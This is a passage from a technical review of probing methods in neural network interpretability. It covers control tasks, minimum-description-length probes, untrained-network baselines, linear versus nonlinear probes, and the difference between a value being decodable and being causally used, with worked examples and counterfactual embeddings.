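Ranking layers by the control-task gap can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap was larger on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe is more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to identify from it, not because it represents parts of speech better.

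Pimentel and colleagues object that a control task rewards probes for being bad at memorising. They argue that the ideal solution to the task is a lookup table, and that looking things up is part of knowing a language. They also disagree with Hewitt and Liang about a particular error. Hewitt and Liang's nonlinear probe often mislabelled "Systems", in the company name "Environmental Systems Co.", as a plural name, a mistake the linear probe made less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the nonlinear probe combined separate signs of a plural and of a name. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the nonlinear probe made fewer errors overall, so it is less likely to mislead.

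Another objection is to the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) read parts of speech out of a language model by prompting it, without a separate classifier. The method scored about 94% on real tags and 74% on random ones. It ranked worst of the methods compared by control-task gap, but another test in the same paper supported the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption about random labels. Because the random tag depends on the word, an activation that identifies the word also determines its random tag.

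A control task for a² would give each of the 113 values of a its own random label. If the activations at P identify a, a linear probe might learn the random labels as well as the squares, leaving no gap between the two accuracies. If the activations hold only a², the probe can't distinguish 5 from 108, which usually have different random labels, so it should get only about half of the labels right. The probe is identical in both cases, so the difference comes from the network. The control would therefore test what the activations distinguish, not measure the probe's capacity.

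Researchers still use control tasks, and now design them to test for specific shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activations from a language model's written reasoning to predict whether an interchange intervention with a given activation would succeed. Interventions with activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gave all activations at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUC than this second control, so they had detected more than position. On Llama 3.1 8B their average lead was 0.284, and on Qwen 2.5 7B it was 0.263.

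A small gap doesn't show that a value is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that a small gap leaves open whether the probe relied on irrelevant features. The review takes a large gap as a sign that the activations encode the property, which is reasonable if "encode" means that the real labels are easier to learn than arbitrary ones. But a large gap doesn't show that later layers use the property.

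### Paying for the probe in bits

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how much work a probe does. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A probe that predicts the labels well lets her send them in fewer bits, but Bob needs the probe too, so the total must include the bits needed to send it.

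Their online code includes this cost without sending the probe itself. Alice sends the first few labels with no compression. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all n labels. With K classes and blocks ending at t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

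The sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. A label takes one bit to encode if the probe gives it probability 1/2, and two bits if the probe gives it probability 1/4.

Suppose 16 labels from four classes are split into blocks that end after 4, 8 and 16 labels. Sending them without a probe takes 2 bits each, or 32 bits in total. The table uses invented probabilities to compare real labels, which the probe learns quickly, with random labels, which it learns slowly.

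| Labels sent | Real: probability of correct label | Real: bits | Random: probability of correct label | Random: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1/4 (no probe yet) | 8 | 1/4 (no probe yet) | 8 |
| 5–8 | 1/2 | 4 | 1/4 | 8 |
| 9–16 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1/2 | 8 |
| Total | | 13.2 | | 24 |

A probe trained on much more data might reach the same accuracy on both sets. The code lengths would still differ, because they depend on how many examples the probe needed to reach that accuracy.

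Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 in the table is the vector ELMo computes for each word without using its context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code length, real labels | Code length, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
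| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. A word's random tag never changes, while its real tag can depend on context that layer 0 lacks. Code length was still much shorter for the real tags. Voita and Titov tried ten probe sizes at this layer. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them, but code length was shorter for the real tags for all ten.

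They also tried a second code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly and uses fewer bits for weights that needn't be precise. Training under this code removes units the probe doesn't need. At layer 1, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260. The first code measures effort by the amount of data and the second by the size of the probe, but they gave similar results.

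Description length comes closer than accuracy to measuring the "ease of extraction" that Pimentel and colleagues wanted. It also removes the need to choose one correct size of probe, since a large probe can compete if its better predictions save more bits than its extra complexity adds. But Alice and Bob still have to agree on a type of probe and a training method, and a value that takes few bits to transmit with one type may take many with another.

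### Untrained networks and raw inputs

A baseline keeps the probe and the labels the same and changes the probe's input. The input often comes from a network of the same design with random weights. Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's layers above the word vectors with untrained ones. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.3% on this untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer, so judging by accuracy alone, training seems to have made almost no difference. The control-task gap differed more, at 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. Voita and Titov found a similar contrast on a different collection of text. Their probe scored 97.8% on the trained first layer, with a code length of 192 kbit, and 95.7% on its untrained counterpart, with a code length of 294 kbit.

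Linear probes can succeed on random networks because a wide enough layer with random weights computes so many different nonlinear functions of the input that some weighted sum of them comes close to almost any smooth function of it. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) draws on this known result about random features. In the paper's simulation with two hidden quantities, about 100 random units were enough for nearly perfect linear decoding. The nonlinear computation that a linear probe can't do may therefore come from the network's random weights rather than from anything it has learned.

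Real networks may be too narrow for this effect to dominate. Kutluozen and colleagues probed DINOv3, an image model, for the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. The average R² was 0.88 for the trained network and 0.33 for an untrained copy. But both results used the same fixed penalty on large weights, which disadvantaged the untrained copy because its useful signals were weaker. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the untrained copy's R² rose to 0.66, which shows that a baseline needs as much tuning as the probe it is meant to check.

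The other common baseline is the raw input. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. They trained 50 nonlinear probes for each estimate and kept the best. In English, the BERT probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech, and the fastText probe left 0.39. In six of the eleven languages, BERT did no better than fastText. In Turkish it left 0.36 bits, compared with 0.23 for fastText. In theory BERT can't do worse, because its vector also identifies the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to limited training data. Their results show that even the best of 50 flexible probes can fall well short of extracting all the available information.

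For a² in the arithmetic network, the raw-input baseline is perfect because even a linear probe can learn a table of squares. A network that merely copied a and b to P could therefore produce the same linear result for a² as one that squares them. The sum a + b is harder for any probe because it depends on two inputs at once. The contrast between 100% on a² and 0% on a + b is therefore weaker evidence of squaring than it looks. The circuit-probing check with 5 and 108, which tests whether the outputs group numbers by their square, is stronger evidence.

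### Why linear readout works so often

Linear probes find many properties in transformers, even though transformers contain many nonlinear steps. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) attribute this to the parts of a transformer that read the residual stream linearly. Unembedding is a matrix multiplication, and so is the transformation that attention applies to the information it copies.

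Their central theorem concerns a feature that such a matrix can read. The reading is a weighted sum, w · h. If two contexts have the same value of the feature and require the same reading, then

w · h₁ = w · h₂, so w · (h₁ − h₂) = 0

The two activations may differ in any direction perpendicular to w, but their components along w must be equal. The feature therefore occupies the same directions in every context, which is necessary for a linear probe to work on new inputs.

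The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because its definition of a suitable feature already requires the feature to be linearly decodable. It explains why linear features have fixed directions, but not why a network's intermediate values should be linear. Assuming linear decodability is safe for the final answer, which the unembedding step has to read. It is less safe for a² after the attention block, because there is still an MLP block before the answer. Saurez and colleagues also exclude features that act by determining the attention pattern, since computing the pattern multiplies two activations together.

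They tested the idea by training two-layer transformers to divide modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear unembedding. In one case the network answered about 95% of validation problems correctly, but a linear probe for the answer was right on only about 20%. This couldn't have happened with a linear unembedding, which would itself have been a linear probe with 95% accuracy. With other random seeds, the network arranged the numbers in a circle and linear probes succeeded, so a network with a nonlinear final step can represent the answer linearly but doesn't have to.

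*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the next layer's neurons amount to linear probes. Each one takes a weighted sum of its inputs before applying a nonlinearity, so a linearly decodable value is directly available to a single neuron. But several neurons together can compute a nonlinear function, so the network can also use values that no linear probe would find.

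### Reading a gap between the two

A nonlinear probe can read some values that a linear probe cannot, such as those that depend on a combination of two features. In a simple example, an activation stores two features, u and v, each either +1 or −1, and the label records whether they are equal. A linear probe computes a score w₁u + w₂v + c. This score averages c over both the two equal cases and the two unequal cases, so no threshold can separate them. The product uv does separate them, since it is 1 when the features are equal and −1 when they differ. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, built activations of this kind. A linear probe got 50.1% of cases right, and a quadratic probe, which can multiply entries of the activation together, got all of them right.

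This gap shows that the activation contains enough information to work out whether u and v are equal, and that no single direction records the answer. It doesn't show whether a later layer of the network does the multiplication or only the probe does. Similarly, the nonlinear probes on Lepori and colleagues' two-task network don't show whether the network or only the probe computes the ignored number.

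Lee and Kondor propose a middle ground between linear probes and unrestricted ones. A network's final activations can be stretched, rotated or shifted without changing its output, provided that the weights applied to them change to match. A good type of probe should be able to give the same answers before and after such a change. They prove that if the possible probe functions also form a finite-dimensional linear space, the only options are polynomials up to a fixed degree, which is 1 for linear probes and 2 for quadratic probes. This second condition excludes MLP probes of a fixed size, which meet the first.

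Quadratic probes can also outperform linear ones on real language. Lee and Kondor tested whether a subject and verb agree in number, which depends on comparing a feature of one word with a feature of the other. On three Pythia language models, a quadratic probe restricted to a single product had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.96, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for a linear probe. An unrestricted quadratic probe is more expressive, but it overfitted the limited training data and had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.87.

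A linear probe can also fail on a value that the network stores linearly. In superposition, a network stores far more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Each feature still adds its own fixed vector to the activation, but the overlaps interfere with a linear readout. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* finds a measurable difference between what linear and nonlinear decoding can recover in this setting. The choice of labels can also make a linear probe do worse than a nonlinear one. In a network trained on the board game Othello, this gap closed once researchers relabelled the pieces.

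Sometimes the difference in accuracy between linear and nonlinear probes doesn't affect the conclusion. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) found that nonlinear probes raised accuracy overall but left the ranking of the models and the trend across layers unchanged, so it kept linear probes for its main experiments. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a case where the choice mattered more, in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

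If linear and nonlinear probes both fail, a weak probe is a less likely explanation. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) found that linear probes of DINOv3 recovered physical quantities less accurately in what it calls the intense regime. An MLP probe and a small transformer probe showed the same decline, so the paper attributes it to the activations. Such a result does not prove that the information is missing, as the a + b example shows.

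The choice between linear and nonlinear also arises in intervention experiments. To test whether a network carries out a hypothesised algorithm, a researcher has to specify a map between activations and the algorithm's values. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this map may be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm, so passing the test would not be evidence that the network carries out the algorithm. Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this problem, but only by assuming that the network stores its values linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose a level of complexity between these two extremes.

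## Can a network hold a decodable value that it does not use?

A network with three hidden numbers is enough to show that it can. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, wrote down the weights of such a network by hand, so there is no doubt about how it works. It takes three whole numbers from 0 to 9, i, j and k, and outputs their sum. A plausible hypothesis is that it adds i and j first and then adds k. What it computes is

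h₁ = i + j, h₂ = i + j + k, h₃ = k

output = 0 × h₁ + 1 × h₂ + 0 × h₃

For i = 1, j = 2 and k = 3, the hidden numbers are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe for i + j needs no training, because it can copy h₁ and be right on every input. But h₁ has an output weight of zero, so changing it cannot change the output.

An interchange intervention shows whether the network uses a decodable value. The table gives the results of copying one hidden number at a time from a run on 4, 5, 6 into the run on 1, 2, 3.

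| Hidden number | Value for 1, 2, 3 | Value for 4, 5, 6 | Output after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ = i + j | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| h₂ = i + j + k | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| h₃ = k | 3 | 6 | 6 |

If the network used h₁ as its first sum, copying it would give 9 + 3 = 12, but the output stays at 6. In the last row, the network does use k, since k is part of h₂, but it doesn't use the copy of k in h₃. Anyone who claims that a value is unused therefore has to say where in the network it is unused.

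Further training would not necessarily remove the idle parts. This network makes no errors, so the training signal for every weight is zero, and only an added penalty on large weights would shrink h₁. A network built by hand shows only that idle values are possible, and experiments are needed to find out whether they occur in trained networks.

### A square that the task does not need

Lepori and colleagues' network for computing (a² + b) mod 113 is a simple example. The task doesn't require b², but linear and nonlinear probes both decoded it perfectly. Both kinds of probe had also decoded a² long before the network generalised.

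Lepori and colleagues' explanation is that a probe can decode both squares from the identities of a and b. The answer depends on b, so the activation at P must carry information that distinguishes the values of b, and a probe can learn to map each value to its square. The same is true of a² early in training, because a network can't memorise its problems without distinguishing the values of a.

Two other methods gave a different picture from the probes. Circuit probing, which tests whether part of the network groups numbers by their square, scored 54.9% on b², where identity alone would give about 50%. On a² it rose gradually and passed 90% before epoch 10,000. Lepori and colleagues also used distributed alignment search, which learns which part of an activation to swap between runs. By that test a² became more important to the answer as training went on, and b² never mattered. (Erasing what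 a linear probe can read about b² does lower accuracy, but it also destroys information about b.)

This example is limited because the probe did the squaring, so b² was arguably never in the network in any interesting sense. A stronger example would use a value that depends on several inputs at once, which a lookup table for one symbol couldn't supply.

### A quotient that the output does not read

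Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to extract one digit of a number written in another base. The input gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from the right starting at 0. The answer is

y = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where the brackets mean rounding down. For N = 100, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient is 100 / 16 = 6.25, which rounds down to 6, and 6 mod 16 is 6. For D = 0 the answer is 4. In other words, 100 is 6 sixteens and 4 ones.

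The formula suggests an algorithm that computes Bᴰ, divides N by it, rounds down, and then takes the remainder. Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer networks from different random seeds, with N up to 999 and B from 2 to 30. They tested the networks on combinations of N and B that were not in the training data. Mean accuracy was 99.83%, and two of the three networks made no mistakes.

They then fitted linear regression probes at every layer and token position. The table gives the best result for each value, along with the R² of a linear regression on the three input numbers themselves.

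| Value | Where the probe did best | Probe R² | R² from N, B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bᴰ | Position of D, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N / Bᴰ | Position of D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ | Position of D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | Output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The values come out in the order expected from the staged algorithm, and the probes do far better than the raw inputs. These results look like good evidence for the algorithm, but the raw-input baseline is easy to beat. It treats N, B and D as three quantities, while the network gives each digit its own vector, so a linear readout can assign any number to any digit.

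The baseline from untrained networks was more worrying, because the same design with random weights already allowed substantial decoding of the intermediate values, in some cases nearly as good as after training. Darade and Thorat measured what training added as a share of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect score of 1. Raising R² from 0.90 to 0.93, for example, would close 30% of the gap. Training closed 98% of the gap for Bᴰ at layer 0 and 89.1% for the answer at layer 9. For the quotient, it closed at most 32.8%, at layer 6.

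To find out what the network uses, Darade and Thorat first blocked attention from the output positions to the position of D, where the quotient is easiest to decode. Information can move from D to the output positions only through attention. Blocking it in all ten layers cut accuracy to 32.06%. Accuracy was 99.75% when they blocked only layers 4 to 9 and 91.04% when they blocked layers 2 to 9, but it fell to 35.06% when they also blocked layer 1. Attention in layer 1 reads what layer 0 left at the position of D, so the output depends most on an early state, before the quotient is most decodable.

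Blocking attention can put a network into a state it would never normally be in, so they also did a swap. While the network ran on one problem, they replaced what the output positions read from D, at every layer, with the corresponding vectors from a donor problem. The donor differed from the original in exactly one of the three inputs and always had a different answer.

Suppose the original problem is N = 100, B = 16, D = 1, with the answer 6, and the donor has N = 200, with the answer 12. If the output positions read the quotient from D, the swap gives them 12.5 instead of 6.25, and the answer should change to 12. If they read only which digit to extract, the answer should stay 6, because both problems ask for digit 1.

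| Donor differs in | Original answer kept | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| N only | 100% | 0% |
| B only | 100% | 0% |
| D only | 0% | 99.84% |

The output positions receive D through this route, but nothing that depends on N or B. The quotient can be decoded, but this route doesn't pass it on. The result for D also shows that the swap works, so a weak intervention can't explain why the other two rows are empty.

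Darade and Thorat limit their claim to one route, from the position of D to the output. They did not work out how the output positions combine what they receive, and the network may compute the quotient there and use that copy instead of the one at D. To check whether the quotient arrived by other routes, they searched for a small set of attention connections that could do most of the task. They found one that reached 93.40% accuracy with about a fifth of the possible connections. In it, N, B and D travelled to the output mostly separately. Other such sets may exist, but of the 18 connections between positions that the search kept in at least one of the three networks, it kept 17 in all three.

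### Why a value can be decodable but idle

The simplest reason is that the activation carries some or all of the input, and a probe can work out the value from that. This happened with b², and it happens with language too. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it was useless for the task. They then froze the networks and trained a nonlinear probe to tell past from present in other sentences. The probe was 82.8% accurate on one of these networks, compared with 82.9% on a network trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs.

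Most of that information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the two scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. Both were still above the 50% expected from guessing, so the initial vectors don't account for all of the information. In an artificial version of the task, the task was to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, and half the strings, chosen at random, had a letter c inserted somewhere later on. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of it, which suggests that networks with spare capacity keep information that the task doesn't require.

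A second reason is that the probe may be reading a different value, one that the network does use and that correlates with the label. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may instead be reading which word it is. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a probe can put weight on a correlated value even when the labelled value alone would give it 100% accuracy.

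For example, suppose an activation has two entries, the first recording the labelled value and the second recording something the task uses. Two training examples with a positive label have activations (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two with a negative label have (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first entry alone separates them perfectly, but standard training, given enough time, also moves the probe's boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. A probe that uses only the first entry leaves two examples at a distance of 1, while one that weights both entries equally puts all four at a distance of about 1.41. Training therefore favours the probe that uses both. The second entry helps because it agrees with the label in the two examples that are nearest the boundary when the probe uses only the first entry, even though it disagrees in the other two.

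The third reason is that a value can be a by-product of some other computation. A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, so an operation the network needs at one position also runs at all the others. Darade and Thorat suggest this explanation for the quotient but did not test it. Weights that help combine N, B and D at the output may produce similar combinations at the position of D, where the network does not use them. Layers with random weights can also make a value decodable as a by-product, as the high scores of their untrained networks suggest.

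### Readable in one place, used in another

A network can also use a value without using the particular copy that a probe decodes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image transformer that counts objects. It divides the picture into patches, each with its own activation, and has an extra position that gathers information from the whole picture for the final answer. In the last layers, linear probes could decode the total count from the activation of a single object's patch with over 90% accuracy. Swapping that activation for one from a picture with a different count did not change the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that the count had already moved to the extra position by then.

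In the middle layers, by contrast, probes could barely read the count from an object's patch, but swapping it with the same object's patch from another picture could change the answer from 1 to 2. The network evidently used information there that a linear probe couldn't turn into a reliable count. With three or four objects, the swaps pushed the answer in the right direction but often didn't reach the right number. A search for used values limited to layers where probes do well would have missed these layers and picked the wrong ones.

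A network can also use a decodable value on some inputs but not on others. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) studied cases where a language model picked the wrong answer from a set of candidates. In one condition, a linear probe on the last layer's activations recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of these cases, about 37 times the rate expected from guessing. The correct answer was present in the last layer but did not determine the output. The model may well use the same information on inputs it answers correctly.

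### What would count as evidence of use

Geiger and colleagues turn the definition of causal use into an exact test by comparing two interventions. While the hypothesised algorithm runs on one input, the first intervention replaces its intermediate value with the value from a second input. The other intervention does the same with the corresponding activation in the network. The hypothesis holds fully if the two outputs agree for every pair of inputs.

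Some pairs of inputs cannot show whether the network uses h₁. Suppose we copy h₁ from a run on 2, 1, 7 into the run on 1, 2, 3. Both first sums are 3, so the hypothesis predicts an unchanged answer of 6, and the network outputs 6. But it would also output 6 if h₁ had no effect on the answer. Geiger and colleagues therefore pay special attention to pairs for which the predicted answer differs from the original one.

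They applied the test to a version of BERT they had trained to judge the logical relation between two sentences, such as whether one contradicts the other. The hypothesised algorithm first works out how the phrases of the two sentences relate. Probes for one of these intermediate values, the relation between the two object phrases, succeeded at almost every layer and position examined, even after accuracy on a control task was subtracted. Swaps produced the predicted answers at only a few places. Even there, they worked for only some pairs of inputs, so the conclusion applies only to the subset of examples on which they worked.

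Exact predictions are harder to make for a large language model, so researchers can often test only whether an edit changes the output more than a comparable random edit does. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality* for a probe that detects truth in Gemma 2 9B. They instructed the model to answer true-or-false questions wrongly, and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits an activation into thousands of separate features, to see what the probe was responding to. Only 2 of the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe were also among the 16 to which the model's answer was most sensitive.

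Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%, which gives a baseline for interpreting the 6%. The probe-only features had the largest effect on the probe's output. So one probe can draw on both features the network uses and features it mostly doesn't use, and the probe's accuracy doesn't show the proportions.

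A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested Pythia language models of six sizes at eight points in training. A linear probe could decode the target value almost perfectly from the first point on, but in 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training point, pushing the activation along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing it in random directions. The models may still have used the value in some of these 43 cases, because the edit used only one direction at one place, and the direction that best separates the labels may not be the one that later layers use.

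Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, met a similar difficulty in small transformers that had to close nested brackets of several types in the right order. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was, but removing the residual-stream directions that carried this depth had almost no effect. Preventing a closing bracket from attending to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection cut it by about 1 point. However, when the researchers intervened on the vectors from which attention computes where to look, they found signs that depth helps direct attention to the right bracket.

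A changed output doesn't prove that the network uses the labelled value either. In the four-example case above, the probe weights both entries of the activation equally, so an edit that follows the probe would change both. If the network used only the second entry, its output would still change, and we might wrongly conclude that it uses the first. We can distinguish the two explanations by checking whether the new output is the one that changing the labelled value alone would produce.

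## How are counterfactual embeddings made, and what did they first show?

A researcher makes a counterfactual embedding by editing an activation until a fixed probe predicts a different value from it. The researcher then feeds the edited activation to the model's later layers to see whether the output changes to match. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) introduced the method in *What if This Modified That?* to test whether BERT uses the grammatical structure that probes can decode from it.

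### An earlier edit to verb number

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) had already used probes to edit activations. They studied an LSTM language model, which processes a sentence one word at a time and carries information forward in its internal state. They trained probes on that state to predict whether the main verb should be singular or plural. After the network had processed the subject, they paused it and used the gradient of the probe's error to move the activation slightly in the direction that would reduce the error fastest. They then let the network continue.

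After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the unedited network gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than the correct "suggests". The edit made "suggests" clearly more probable. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on 41 sentences with several words between subject and verb, a gain of about 3 sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on 369 nonsense versions of them, a gain of about 18. Because the edits always pushed towards the correct grammatical number, the experiment showed that a probe could help repair errors, but it did not show that a probe could make the network's output match any value the researcher chose.

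### The algorithm

Tucker, Qian and Levy split the network after layer k. The first part turns an input into an activation, which they write as z (h in the formulas above), and the second part turns z into an output. The method has seven steps:

1. Train a probe g to predict the value from activations at layer k, then freeze the probe.
2. Run the first k layers on an input and record the activation z.
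3. Choose a different value v, and start with z′ = z.
4. Compute the probe's loss L(g(z′), v), which is low when the probe reports v.
5. Change z′ slightly to lower the loss: z′ ← z′ − η ∇L, where ∇L is the gradient with respect to z′ and η sets the step size.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the loss stops improving.
7. Run the remaining layers on z′ and compare the output with the original one.

For a softmax probe, the loss is the cross-entropy for the chosen value. Changing a² from 25 to 49 in the arithmetic network, for example, means minimising

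L = −log p(49 | z′)

Training a probe changes its weights so that its predictions from fixed activations fit the true labels. Editing an activation keeps those weights fixed and changes the activation so that the probe's prediction fits a chosen label.

Tucker and colleagues made the updates using Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each entry, with a learning rate of 0.0001. They stopped when the loss had not improved for 5,000 consecutive updates. This limit, known as the patience, seemed to matter little, since values from 50 to 5,000 gave similar results in brief tests.

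The loss used to make counterfactual embeddings contains only the probe's error, with no penalty for distance from the original activation z. The result stays close to z only if gradient descent happens to find a nearby solution. With a softmax probe, the loss also keeps falling as the probe assigns the new value a higher probability, so the edit can continue well after the probe first predicts that value.

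The word "counterfactual" comes from the study of causation. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues, 2023) describes a ladder with three levels, due to Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie: seeing that two things go together, doing something to find out its effect, and imagining what would have happened if something had been different. Counterfactual questions are at the third level, and answering them requires a model of what causes what. Tucker and colleagues use the term because z′ is meant to represent what z would have been if the features behind the probe's output had been different. But gradient descent is guided only by the probe, so it guarantees at most that the probe outputs the new value. The network might never produce an activation like z′ from any real input.

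### What each outcome means

Tucker and colleagues write z_p for the features in z that the probe uses and z_m for those that the later layers use. The two sets may be identical, partly overlap or have nothing in common. The edit changes z_p by design, so if the output changes, the edit also changed something in z_m.

In the earlier example from the arithmetic network, a = 5, b = 3, and the answer is 16. If an edit changes the probe's output for a² from 25 to 49, the new value implies an answer of 40.

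| Output after the edit | What it suggests | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | The later layers use features that the probe reads, and treat them as a² | Whether the same holds for other inputs and other new values |
| 16 | The later layers don't use the features that the edit changed | Whether they use another copy of a² |
| Any other number | The edit changed something the later layers use, but not cleanly from one square to another | Whether the network uses a² at all |

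Lepori and colleagues measure each part of this test separately. After an edit, they check how often the probe outputs the new value, how often the network keeps its original answer, and how often the network gives the answer that the new value implies. The last of these is the counterfactual accuracy. In their arithmetic experiments, the edited networks mostly gave neither the original answer nor the implied one, so the outcome in the third row of the table can occur in practice.

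Tucker and colleagues were especially interested in edits that changed both the probe's prediction and the network's output. They reasoned that if only the probe's prediction changed, the probe itself might be computing the sentence structure from information that the network uses in some other way.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an activation has two entries, and a linear probe with weights w = (3, 4) and no bias outputs "yes" when its score is positive. For z = (−1, 0), the score is 3 × (−1) + 4 × 0 = −3, so the probe outputs "no". We want to move z until the score is +3.

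Moving at right angles to w doesn't change the score, so the shortest edit goes straight along w. Its length depends on how far the score has to rise:

edit = (new score − old score) / ‖w‖² × w = 6/25 × (3, 4) = (0.72, 0.96)

Here ‖w‖² is 3² + 4² = 25. Adding the edit gives z′ = (−0.28, 0.96), with a score of −0.84 + 3.84 = 3. If the loss is the squared distance from the target score, plain gradient descent with small steps reaches the same point, because the gradient is always a multiple of w.

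The effect on the output depends on the later layers. The table shows three possibilities for a network that answers "yes" when its later layers compute a positive value from the activation.

| Reading by the later layers | Before the edit | After the edit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3z₁ + 4z₂ | −3 | 3 | Changes to "yes" |
| 4z₁ − 3z₂ | −4 | −4 | Stays "no" |
| z₁ only | −1 | −0.28 | Stays "no" |

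In the second row, the network and the probe rely on perpendicular directions, so the edit doesn't affect the network's reading. In the third, they share a feature, and the edit moves the network's reading most of the way to zero but not past it. A target score of 10 would have raised z₁ to 0.56 and changed the answer, so an unchanged answer can mean that the edit was too small. Measuring probabilities, as Tucker and colleagues did, would be more likely to detect the shift in the third row than recording only the final answer.

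The optimiser also affects the edit. Adam scales each entry's steps by the recent size of that entry's gradient, so in this example it moves both entries equally, although the probe's weights on them differ. It ends at about (−0.14, 0.86), which also has a score of 3. The reading in the second row would move from −4 to about −3.14, even though the probe ignores that direction. With hundreds of entries, Adam can also make sizeable changes to entries that barely affect the probe.

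### Probing for the structure of a sentence

Tucker and colleagues took a sentence's parse tree, which records how its words depend on each other, as the value to change. In "The dog chased the cat", the verb "chased" is the root. "Dog" and "cat" each link to "chased", and each "the" links to its noun. A word's depth is the number of links between it and the root, so "cat" has depth 1 and each "the" has depth 2. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "dog" and "cat" are at distance 2.

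Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, designed a probe for each quantity. Both multiply the activations by a learned matrix B and then measure a squared length:

predicted distance between words i and j = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

predicted depth of word i = ‖Bhᵢ‖²

Each probe has its own matrix B, which is the only part that training adjusts, so researchers call these linear probes, although the squaring isn't linear. Training the distance probe minimises the average gap between predicted and true distances over all pairs of words. The set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total predicted distance then gives a tree.

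On layer 15 of BERT-large, the distance probe placed 82.5% of the links correctly, compared with 59.8% on a baseline that fed word vectors into an untrained network layer. Linking each word to the next gave 48.9%. The depth probe identified the root of the sentence 89.4% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the untrained baseline. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such probes are more likely to link words that are close together in the sentence and do poorly on deeply nested structures, though they still far outperform the baselines. An edit made through a distance probe might therefore change information about word order as well as the parse tree.

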